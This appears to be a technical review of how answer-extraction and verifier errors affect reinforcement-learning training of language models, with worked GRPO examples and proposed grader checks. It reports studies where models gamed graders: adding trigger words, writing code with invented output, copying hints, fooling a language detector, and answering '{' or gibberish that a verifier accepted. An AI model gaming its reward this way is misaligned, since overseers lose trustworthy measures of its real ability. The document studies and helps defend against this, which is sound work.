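In the audit of the 0.5B model, for example, 28 percent of the responses were right. The last-number rule marked 128 of the 140 right responses and 5 of the 360 wrong ones as correct. The formula gives 0.28 × 0.914 + 0.72 × 0.014 = 0.266, which is the accuracy measured with that rule.

Training can raise the expected reward in three ways. For small changes, the gain is approximately

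$$\Delta E[R] \approx (c-f)\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta c + (1-a)\,\Delta f.$$

A model can raise its reward by answering more questions correctly, by writing its right answers where the grader can read them, or by writing more wrong answers that the grader accepts. A weak model has more to gain from false credit. At 28 percent accuracy, a one-point rise in *f*, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, adds 0.72 points of reward, but at 95 percent accuracy it adds only 0.05.

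### What two grading errors do to one update

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one question and three are right. The grader credits two of the right responses and one wrong response, so the average reward is 3/8. GRPO subtracts this average from each response's reward. The table compares the results with those from an accurate grader.

| Response | Number | Reward | Reward minus average | With an accurate grader |
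|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, credited | 2 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
| Wrong, credited | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Right, missed | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.625 |
| Wrong, not credited | 4 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, 0.484, which gives advantages of about +1.29 and −0.77. The falsely credited response gets the same advantage as the two correctly credited ones, and the missed response gets the same advantage as the wrong ones. An accurate grader would also have credited three responses, so the average score doesn't reveal the two errors, even though both affect the update.

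One bad update does little harm by itself. A habit spreads only if the responses that show it keep earning more than their competitors. If *n* responses in a group share a habit, their pushes before scaling add up to

$$n(\bar{R}_{\text{habit}} - \bar{R}),$$

where the first average covers the responses with the habit and the second covers the whole group. If the falsely credited response shares a habit with one uncredited response, the sum is +0.25 and the habit gains. If it shares the habit with two uncredited responses, the sum is −0.125 and the habit loses. If all eight responses have the habit, the sum is zero.

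### Why training tolerates random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is right, so *c* and *f* stay the same however the model writes. Systematic errors depend on something in the question or the response, such as its format, so the model can change *c* and *f* by writing differently.

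If a grader credits right answers at a constant rate *c* and wrong answers at a constant rate *f*, a model with accuracy *a* has an expected reward of *f* + (*c* − *f*)*a*. If *c* is greater than *f*, the model can raise this reward only by answering more questions correctly. *Checking the Checkers* describes a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which learning speed is proportional to *c* − *f*. Learning slows as this difference shrinks, stops at zero, and reverses if the grader credits wrong answers more often than right ones.

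Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested one kind of random error on short Python problems. With probability *p*, their grader reversed every test result for a group of responses. In the group of eight above, a reversal would credit the other five responses instead of the original three and reverse the sign of every push. The average push is therefore 1 − 2*p* times its accurate value, or 60 percent of it when *p* is 0.2.

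Qwen3-8B's average score stayed within one point of its error-free result at every tested error rate up to 20 percent and was 2.0 points lower at 30 percent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing individual responses seemed to lower scores more than reversing whole groups. At a 10 percent error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals, and 0.900 without errors, although only two runs used individual reversals.

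Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models and training setups. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, although the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues, using a different training setup, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors.

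Extraction errors aren't random in this sense, because they depend on what the model writes. They also tend to occur together. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between rule failures in groups of eight responses to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. If a rule rejects all eight responses, the model learns nothing from that question. Clustering would also make the share of groups with an error lower than the 24 percent estimated earlier for the last-number rule, because that estimate assumed independent errors.

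### Errors that a model can avoid or trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic grading errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The prompt asked for a boxed answer, which an accurate grader could check. They then added faults to that grader and tracked true accuracy separately.

Rejecting right answers mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected right answers that contained a common LaTeX marker, the models stopped using the marker and eventually did about as well as with the accurate grader. The models still learned when the grader rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

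Of the controlled results, this one applies most directly to delimiter rules, which reject right answers in an unexpected form until the model learns the expected one. The delay can be harmful, though. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Xu and colleagues corrected an ordinary rule-based grader to credit right answers it had missed, which raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

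False credit had more varied effects. Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly added it to otherwise valid reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under the accurate grader. When the word was "python", they wrote code followed by invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

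To explain the difference, the researchers calculated the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would get from an accurate grader:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*,$$

where *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of responses containing trigger *t* and *A\** is the advantage under accurate grading. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, because training reinforced behaviour that went with wrong answers. Triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before they could do damage.

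The overall error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors at the start but gave worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

A last-number rule is harder to exploit than these word triggers, because a model still has to end with the gold answer. The format-only reward in the small GRPO study is more like the word triggers, because it credited any number inside the tag, and accuracy also collapsed under it.

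### When many questions accept the same wrong answer

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) kept the rate of false credit constant and varied how many questions accepted the same wrong answer. They used 64 single-digit multiplication questions and a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of each one. The conditions ranged from each question accepting a different wrong answer to all 64 accepting the same one.

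The number of questions matters because they share the model's parameters. When training makes an answer more likely on one question, it can also make that answer more likely on others. Let *u* be the share of questions that accept a wrong answer and *V* the average reward. In the simplest case, each question that accepts the answer pushes it up by 1 − *V*, and each question that rejects it pushes it down by *V*. The average push is

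$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

Training therefore amplifies a wrong answer if the share of questions on which it is accepted exceeds the average reward, and suppresses it otherwise. Since the average reward rises during training, the same answer can be amplified at first and suppressed later. The full theory also weights each question by how often the model gives the wrong answer to it and how strongly an update on that question affects the others.

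The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Before training, about 12.8 percent of credited answers were wrong. With GRPO and groups of eight, this share fell by 10.3 percentage points when each question had its own accepted wrong answer and rose by 66.3 points when all questions had the same one. When each question had a separate copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an answer no longer mattered.

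The point at which suppression turns into amplification is less certain. With the Adam optimiser and exact probabilities, the share rose by an average of only 2.8 points over ten runs when every question accepted the same wrong answer, and one run accounted for much of that rise. At the next higher learning rate, it rose by 60 points. At the two highest rates, even wrong answers that only one question accepted became more common.

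These results also suggest fixing the shared wrong answer first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer gave a final accuracy 8 points higher than removing the separate ones. At a larger learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

### Applying the threshold to positional habits

Li and colleagues studied identical answers. A last-number rule accepts a different number for each question, so a positional habit would have to be a shared way of writing. The same threshold can be applied to such habits only by analogy.

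Putting the answer where the extractor reads it raises the reward on every question the model can solve. In the small GRPO study, tagged responses earned credit 24 percent of the time under the answer-tag rule, compared with 10 percent for all responses. The threshold correctly predicts that tagging will spread.

Training will probably suppress the habit of committing to a wrong answer and then ending on the gold answer, because the last-number rule credited only 1.4 percent of the wrong responses in the audit, compared with 26.6 percent of all responses. The habit could survive if the model learns a version that earns credit far more often, for instance because the prompt contains the gold answer.

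The readout shortcut differs from both habits because it usually gives the right answer when the working is right. In Liu's experiments, Qwen's final answer matched the last number in its reasoning in 97.2 percent of free responses. If the exceptions were independent, about 80 percent of groups of eight responses would contain none. In those groups, every response is consistent with copying, so the reward can't favour copying over its alternatives.

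In the remaining groups, training would strengthen the habit if it earned more reward. Liu's figures imply that Qwen was right in about 68 percent of the responses that matched the last number and 36 percent of those that didn't, so even a perfect extraction rule might favour matching. But the 36 percent figure is based on only 14 responses, which may have come from harder questions.

### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

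Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a model's reward and accuracy move in opposite directions. Let *p* be the share of responses that the grader accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the grader never misses a right answer, accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*). Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling error, accuracy falls whenever

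$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where a dot denotes the rate of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers take over the accepted responses, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the grader accepts more responses overall.

Two effects determine whether *q* grows. First, wrong answers that already earn reward contribute to each update in proportion to their share, which helps them spread. Second, the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones can also make the accepted wrong answers more or less likely. In a simulation where 10 percent of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and accuracy rose together. With 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and with 50 percent it fell throughout.

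The researchers then ran a language-model experiment whose grading comes closest to that of a positional grader. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule in the prompt, then write the resulting 12 digits on a final-answer line. The grader compared only the last two digits with the reference. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose first ten included an error. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit.

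After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of test responses, up from 69.5 percent, while accuracy had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The same thing happened in all five runs and with a different mixture of training examples. Accepted responses earned the same reward whether they solved the problem correctly or copied a hint, but copying was probably the more reliable way to get the last two digits right.

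A grader that checks only the end of an answer can thus train a model to copy instead of solving the problem, in this case with only 320 responses. However, the conditions were unusually favourable to copying, because the hint supplied exactly the digits the grader checked and the model had already learned to copy the hint. GSM8K prompts don't contain the gold answer. The experiment is direct evidence about positional checking but only an analogy for positional extraction, because Moya and colleagues' grader found the whole answer correctly and then checked only the end of it, whereas a last-number rule may read a complete number from the wrong place.

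Moya and colleagues also prove that the prompts, responses and rewards recorded during training aren't enough to detect false credit, because a run in which every accepted response was right could produce the same record. Detecting it requires separate information about correctness. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, and used the results to correct the updates, accuracy reached 95.2 percent.

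### Faults in real code tests

The faults in these experiments were deliberate, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults that already existed in a set of tests for short Python programs. Each problem comes with about three tests, which sometimes pass a wrong program. Zhang trained one set of models with these tests and another with about 105 tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and criteria before collecting the results.

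The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test set, but after 400 steps, models trained with the larger set did only 0.20 points better on new problems. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had chosen in advance. The main comparison used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five seeds per test set. The average effect also stayed below the margin in two other model families.

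False credit didn't grow during training either, although it could have. In 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, so training reinforced only incorrect programs in those groups. But for 9 of 11 persistent errors, the untrained models already produced the same wrong output at least as often among their falsely credited programs. Training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught the models to exploit the tests.

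Some of these rejected programs weren't wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases from the main model and confirmed a program error in 47.6 percent of them. Most of the others resulted from problems with the larger tests or their inputs, or from limits on running time and memory.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that errors like these are less likely to spread because each one belongs to a particular problem. However, Zhang's models kept their existing errors, while the simplest version of the theory predicts that they would lose them. The comparison with answer extraction is only an analogy. A wrong response that ends on the gold answer by chance resembles a wrong program that passes three tests by chance, because neither gives the model a method that works on other problems. By that reasoning, accidental matches should inflate the reward more than they change the model.

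### Random noise in extraction

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested a condition they call extraction noise. Their models explained why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by citing some of ten features of the situation. An exact program could score how well the cited features matched the real reasons. Under extraction noise, the grader randomly changed whether it counted each feature as cited.

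They compared this noise with a grader that checked only whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision. This grader did not penalize irrelevant features, so a model could satisfy it by citing nearly every feature. The models started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Grader used in training | True score after training | Score from the training grader |
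|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| 5% noise per feature | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| 15% noise per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| 30% noise per feature | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |

Arunkumar and colleagues describe noise as diluting the training signal and the sufficiency grader as open to exploitation. Noise of 15 or 30 percent left the models' final true scores about as far below the exact grader's result as the sufficiency grader did. The harm was easier to detect with the noisy graders, which gave low scores, than with the sufficiency grader, which gave nearly perfect scores while the models padded their explanations with irrelevant features.

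The 15 percent figure isn't comparable with Plesner and colleagues' error rates, because 15 percent noise across ten features changes at least one feature in about 80 percent of explanations. Despite its name, the condition also provides little evidence about where an answer appears in a response. The errors were random and unrelated to position, so the model couldn't learn to avoid or trigger them. The results support using a more accurate extractor, but they don't show that a positional extractor encourages copying.

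### Why random rewards sometimes help

If rewards are random, *c* equals *f* and the average push on every response is zero, so the theory of random errors predicts no learning. Yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score. Part of that gain remains when measured from the higher baseline, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it.

Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which in GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20 percent increase, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise to 100. Random updates might therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write, which in this case included useful reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal.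 It reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them partly to model strength, because stronger models write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test problems in the model's earlier training data. It reproduced the improvement on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a newly made test.

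Format may explain part of the improvement that memorisation does not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which also favours memorisation as the main explanation, found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, a test that showed no sign of memorisation. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the paper suggests that the model may simply have learned to present its solutions in a more standard form.

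In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test problems can't explain their results. They took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and trained two of them on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the responses, its own accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points and the later version's by 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version 13.7. Since both versions received the same responses and rewards in each comparison, the difference between their gains must come from the model being trained.

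The largest gains were not typical. One run took the later version from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain across the 16 runs in that condition was only 4.5 points. Random rewards only sometimes push a model towards something useful that it can almost do already.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer after `####`, the best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. The researchers conclude that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour even when the reward contains no information about correctness. That behaviour may include writing the answer after `####`, so some of the gain could come from better format compliance.

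Random rewards don't depend on the response, so they can't favour a particular extraction rule. They would therefore be a useful control in the missing before-and-after experiment on copying. If a model trained with random rewards came to copy distractors as often as one trained with the last-number rule, the extraction rule would be an unlikely cause of the copying.

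## Tests of replacement graders and checks on extraction

Instead of using a positional rule, a harness can have a language model extract the answer. *MathVista* (2023), a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, uses GPT-4 to extract the short answer from the tested model's response. A program then puts that answer in a standard form and scores it.

### Language models as extractors

In a preliminary study of 200 examples, GPT-4 extracted the answer with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. One mistake would have lowered its accuracy to exactly 99.5 percent, so GPT-4 must have got all 200 right. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

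When MathVista's scorer can't match an answer, it picks the option with the closest spelling. Hasan and Lwowski found that this fallback inflated scores by 10 points when applied to raw responses. When a local language model extracted the answers first, the inflation fell to 0.9 points, because only 1 to 4 percent of responses still needed the fallback. These results don't prove that the extracted answer was each response's committed answer, since the audit's human labels covered other benchmarks.

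A language model used for extraction can also err by solving the problem itself and returning its own answer, which a text pattern can't do. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling its extractor not to infer missing answers or correct the reasoning. It counts responses with no clear answer as wrong.

GPT-4's perfect record may not carry over to harder text. *xFinder* (2024), which introduced the trained extractor that Molfese and colleagues later tested, found that even GPT-4 struggled with complex and varied responses. The text patterns in three common evaluation frameworks also did poorly, especially on mathematics. Among the trained extractors, a 16-fold difference in parameters changed accuracy by no more than half a point, so a small extractor may be enough. However, the xFinder extractor seldom detected when a response contradicted itself.

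### Verifiers that judge whether two answers match

Even when extraction is perfect, a program still has to compare the extracted answer with the reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to questions from four maths training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels (kappa 0.93).

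When a rule accepted an answer, the answer was right about 99 percent of the time or more. Rejecting right answers was a much more common error. verl's verifier, which mostly matches strings, rejected 8 to 22 percent of right answers, depending on the dataset, and Math-Verify rejected 5 to 12 percent. The paper's headline average rejection rate of 14 percent fits verl's verifier, while Math-Verify's average is about 7 percent. On general science questions, the three verifiers rejected between 42 and 65 percent of right answers.

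In the printed examples, the rules failed to recognise equivalent answers, such as 45° for π/4, which better extraction wouldn't fix. The rules also marked correct answers wrong more often for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models solve.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that Math-Verify rejected. The table gives the best checkpoint's score from each run, in percent.

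| Verifier used in training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 88.2 | 0.3 | 41.0 |
| Math-Verify alone | 92.8 | 15.3 | 55.0 |
| With an off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 93.3 | 20.4 | 57.3 |
| With a fine-tuned 1.5B model | 93.0 | 17.8 | 55.6 |

The off-the-shelf model raised scores by 2.3 points on average and increased training time by 25.7 percent. It raised the score by only half a point on GSM8K, where answers are plain numbers and it is usually clear whether two answers are equivalent.

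Among correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share the verifier recognised from 49 to 62 percent, and the verifier's acceptances also became more reliable. Despite these gains, the model in training learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. After about 450 training steps, the verifier's rewards rose sharply, and GPT-4o's assessment of the model's responses later fell steeply. In a second experiment with a different training set, the fine-tuned verifier produced a worse model than Math-Verify alone (55.5 against 58.7 percent).

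### Verifiers that resist exploitation

Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. One kind, an explanation in place of an answer, fooled Qwen2.5-Math-7B 61.6 percent of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 37.8 percent. The most resistant verifiers came from the xVerify family, whose models give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. None of the six kinds reported in the main results fooled xVerify-3B more than 1.1 percent of the time.

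xVerify-3B also held up in training. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy reached 21.7 percent on AIME 2024 by step 550. This is the best evidence for a model-based verifier in the study, but step 550 is only about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier failed. A clean run can also be luck. Empty symbols such as "{" fooled the off-the-shelf 1.5B model 23.6 percent of the time, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness.

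Another approach is to train a judge on the strings that fool it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 over ten seeds and prevented all eight collapses. However, a new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar problem with its own verifier. An agent in training learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language-model judge and led it to accept them. Adding a style check stopped the exploit, but like the judge training, it targeted an attack that the researchers had already seen.

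Making a grader more accurate and harder to exploit may also improve the trained model less than expected. According to *Checking the Checkers*, xVerify is a far more accurate classifier than Math-Verify, but using it to supply the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Extracted answers or whole responses

The verifiers in Huang and colleagues' study received an answer that a program had already extracted. If a last-number rule had extracted the wrong number, they would have judged that number. Giving the verifier the whole response avoids this problem, but it changes the verifier's behaviour in other ways.

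In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared grading from the boxed answer alone with grading from the whole response, which averaged 4,553 tokens, on 3,989 expert-level science and maths questions with human labels. The largest xVerify model judged 89.07 percent of responses correctly from the boxed answer and 90.96 percent from the whole response. The fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues' study, however, recognised more right answers from the boxed answer (93.98 percent) than from the whole response (86.36 percent).

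The token limit for the verdict also affected results. When given whole responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct marked 93.7 percent of correct answers as correct with a limit of 8 tokens and 75.9 percent with a limit of about 4,000. Verifiers that reason before deciding gave no valid verdicts within 8 tokens.

The smallest and largest xVerify models swap rates of recognising right answers between the benchmark's two tables for whole responses, which looks like a copying error. Whichever table is correct, every xVerify model recognised only 54 to 65 percent of the right maths answers, so a verifier that resists nonsense can still miss many correct answers.

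In *VerifyBench*, Li and colleagues recommend relying less on extraction. Their data only partly support this, because the responding model was prompted to box its final answer. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about responses that leave the answer unmarked.

### Stricter delimiters

Requiring a delimiter and reading only the answer it marks takes much less compute than running a second model, and it solves the problem of stray numbers after the answer. But it also rewards formatting, as the training runs with `####` showed, and gives no credit for a right answer stated only in words.

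Putting the answer in the right place doesn't guarantee credit either. *BERT-as-a-Judge* separates the errors of text patterns into failures to find an answer and failures to match it to the reference. Gemma 3 models followed the format closely on tasks that required finding an answer in a passage, but scoring with text patterns still substantially underestimated their performance because their answers were often too wordy to match the reference.

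Verifiers can reject a correct answer because of its punctuation. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 gold answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four verifier configurations. Because the meaning is unchanged, every rejection is an error, and no manual labeling is needed. Acceptance ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 percent, even though each configuration was tested only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle. Two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9 percent of pairs. In the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures.

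Xin also found that one grader gave false credit because it accepted any number within 0.01 percent of the gold answer. It accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000, when the gold answer was 10,000 or more, but never when the gold answer was smaller.

A compromise is to look for a boxed answer first and try other patterns if there isn't one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked such a parser by hand on 500 responses and found that it extracted an answer from 98.7 percent, with a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent. The study attributes 47 percent of the failures to contradictory answers, but 1.3 percent of 500 is only six or seven responses, and no whole number of those gives 47 percent. The study leaves responses the parser couldn't read out of its accuracy figure, which makes little difference when they are so rare.

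### What evaluators should report

No repair removes every error, so readers need to know how a grader works and how often it fails. Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting the non-compliance rate (the share of responses that trigger the fallback) and scores under at least two rules. For their multiple-choice benchmarks, one rule would mark unreadable responses wrong and the other would choose the closest option. They also recommend stating which part of the response the parser searches and which candidate it keeps when it finds several.

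The last item matters because a grade can be unreliable even when the model always follows the answer format. Their reasoning model never triggered the fallback, but its score still depended on whether the grader kept the first letter or the last. The true score can also fall outside the range between two published scores, since both rules can miss the same answer. For GSM8K, a marker rule and a last-number rule would be more informative than two marker rules, because they search different places.

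Human readers are needed to determine what a model answered. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that it takes about one person-day per benchmark to label a sample, without showing the readers the gold answer, and to validate a language model that can label the rest. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a larger check. Annotators made 1,200 judgements to compare text patterns with a language-model judge on four tests, including GSM8K. The paper measures agreement by correlation, which doesn't distinguish false credit from missed credit. The sample should include both accepted and rejected responses, because reading only the accepted ones, as Moya and colleagues did to correct their training, can't reveal missed credit.

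Xin proposes reporting the verifier's name, version, extraction settings and software environment with every published score. For training, *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both kinds of error on the model's own responses at the start and end, because the responses change as the model learns. It also recommends tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward, which is how Huang and colleagues caught the policy that answered "{".

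### A check on the grader

An evaluator can test a grader for positional errors by adding an irrelevant number after the committed answer and checking that the grade stays the same. This is a proposal, since no published study appears to have tested this exact check, but it follows the same principle as Xin's rewrites. *Gaia2* also tests its verifier with changes whose correct effect is known in advance.

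The check needs two versions. Adding an arbitrary number to a correct response can reveal missed credit. To reveal false credit, the evaluator has to add the gold answer to a wrong response, because an arbitrary number would rarely match it. The table applies both versions to the question about Natalia's clips, where the gold answer is 72, with each added sentence on a new line.

| Response | Correct grade | Last number | Number after `####` | Gold found anywhere |
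|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48 + 24 = 72. #### 72" | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The same, plus "The clips came in 2 colours." | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "48 + 14 = 62. #### 62" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same, plus "The shop is at 72 High Street." | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |

The last-number rule fails both versions, and the rule that searches for the gold answer anywhere fails the second. The marker rule passes, but a longer addition could still make XTuner's version fail, because it reads only the last 300 characters. An evaluator should therefore vary the length of the addition, and a person should read a few examples to check that none sounds like a correction.

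The share of grades that change measures how fragile the grader is. It doesn't measure the error in a published score, because ordinary responses may rarely end this way. But the same error does occur in practice, as when the confidence line in the layer-skipping study caused it by accident.

### A check on the model

Arunkumar and colleagues found that a verifier that checks only the outcome was no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. To test for copying, the evaluator has to change the reasoning and see what the model does next.

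Suppose the model writes "Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72." The evaluator stops it there, changes 72 to 75 and asks for the final answer. If the model answers 75, its answer followed the edit. If it answers 72, it rejected the planted number, probably by redoing the sum. Any other number suggests the edit disrupted the model in some other way.

A model that answers 75 may have copied the number by position or relied on the working. To help separate these explanations, the evaluator can make a second edit that leaves "48 + 24 = 72" alone and adds "The clips came in 2 colours." A model that copies whatever number comes last would answer 2. Since Liu found that small models copy a wrong number much more often when the text presents it as the answer, a third edit should add "So the answer is 75." The evaluator should also test a control sentence without a number, and try each edit with and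 without room for more reasoning.

Liu and Garcia have used interventions of this kind in experiments. Running them routinely alongside a benchmark score is still a proposal, and no study has established what copying rate should count as a failure. Liu also suggests monitoring how often the final answer matches the last number in the reasoning. This check is easier to run, but it can't distinguish copying from reporting a result.

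The first check tests the grader on a fixed model answer, while the second tests the model by changing the reasoning. A better grader would mark the answer 75 wrong, but the model would still have copied it. It makes sense to run the grader check first because the second check also depends on extracting the model's answers correctly. Garcia's rule that ignored minus signs failed to do this.
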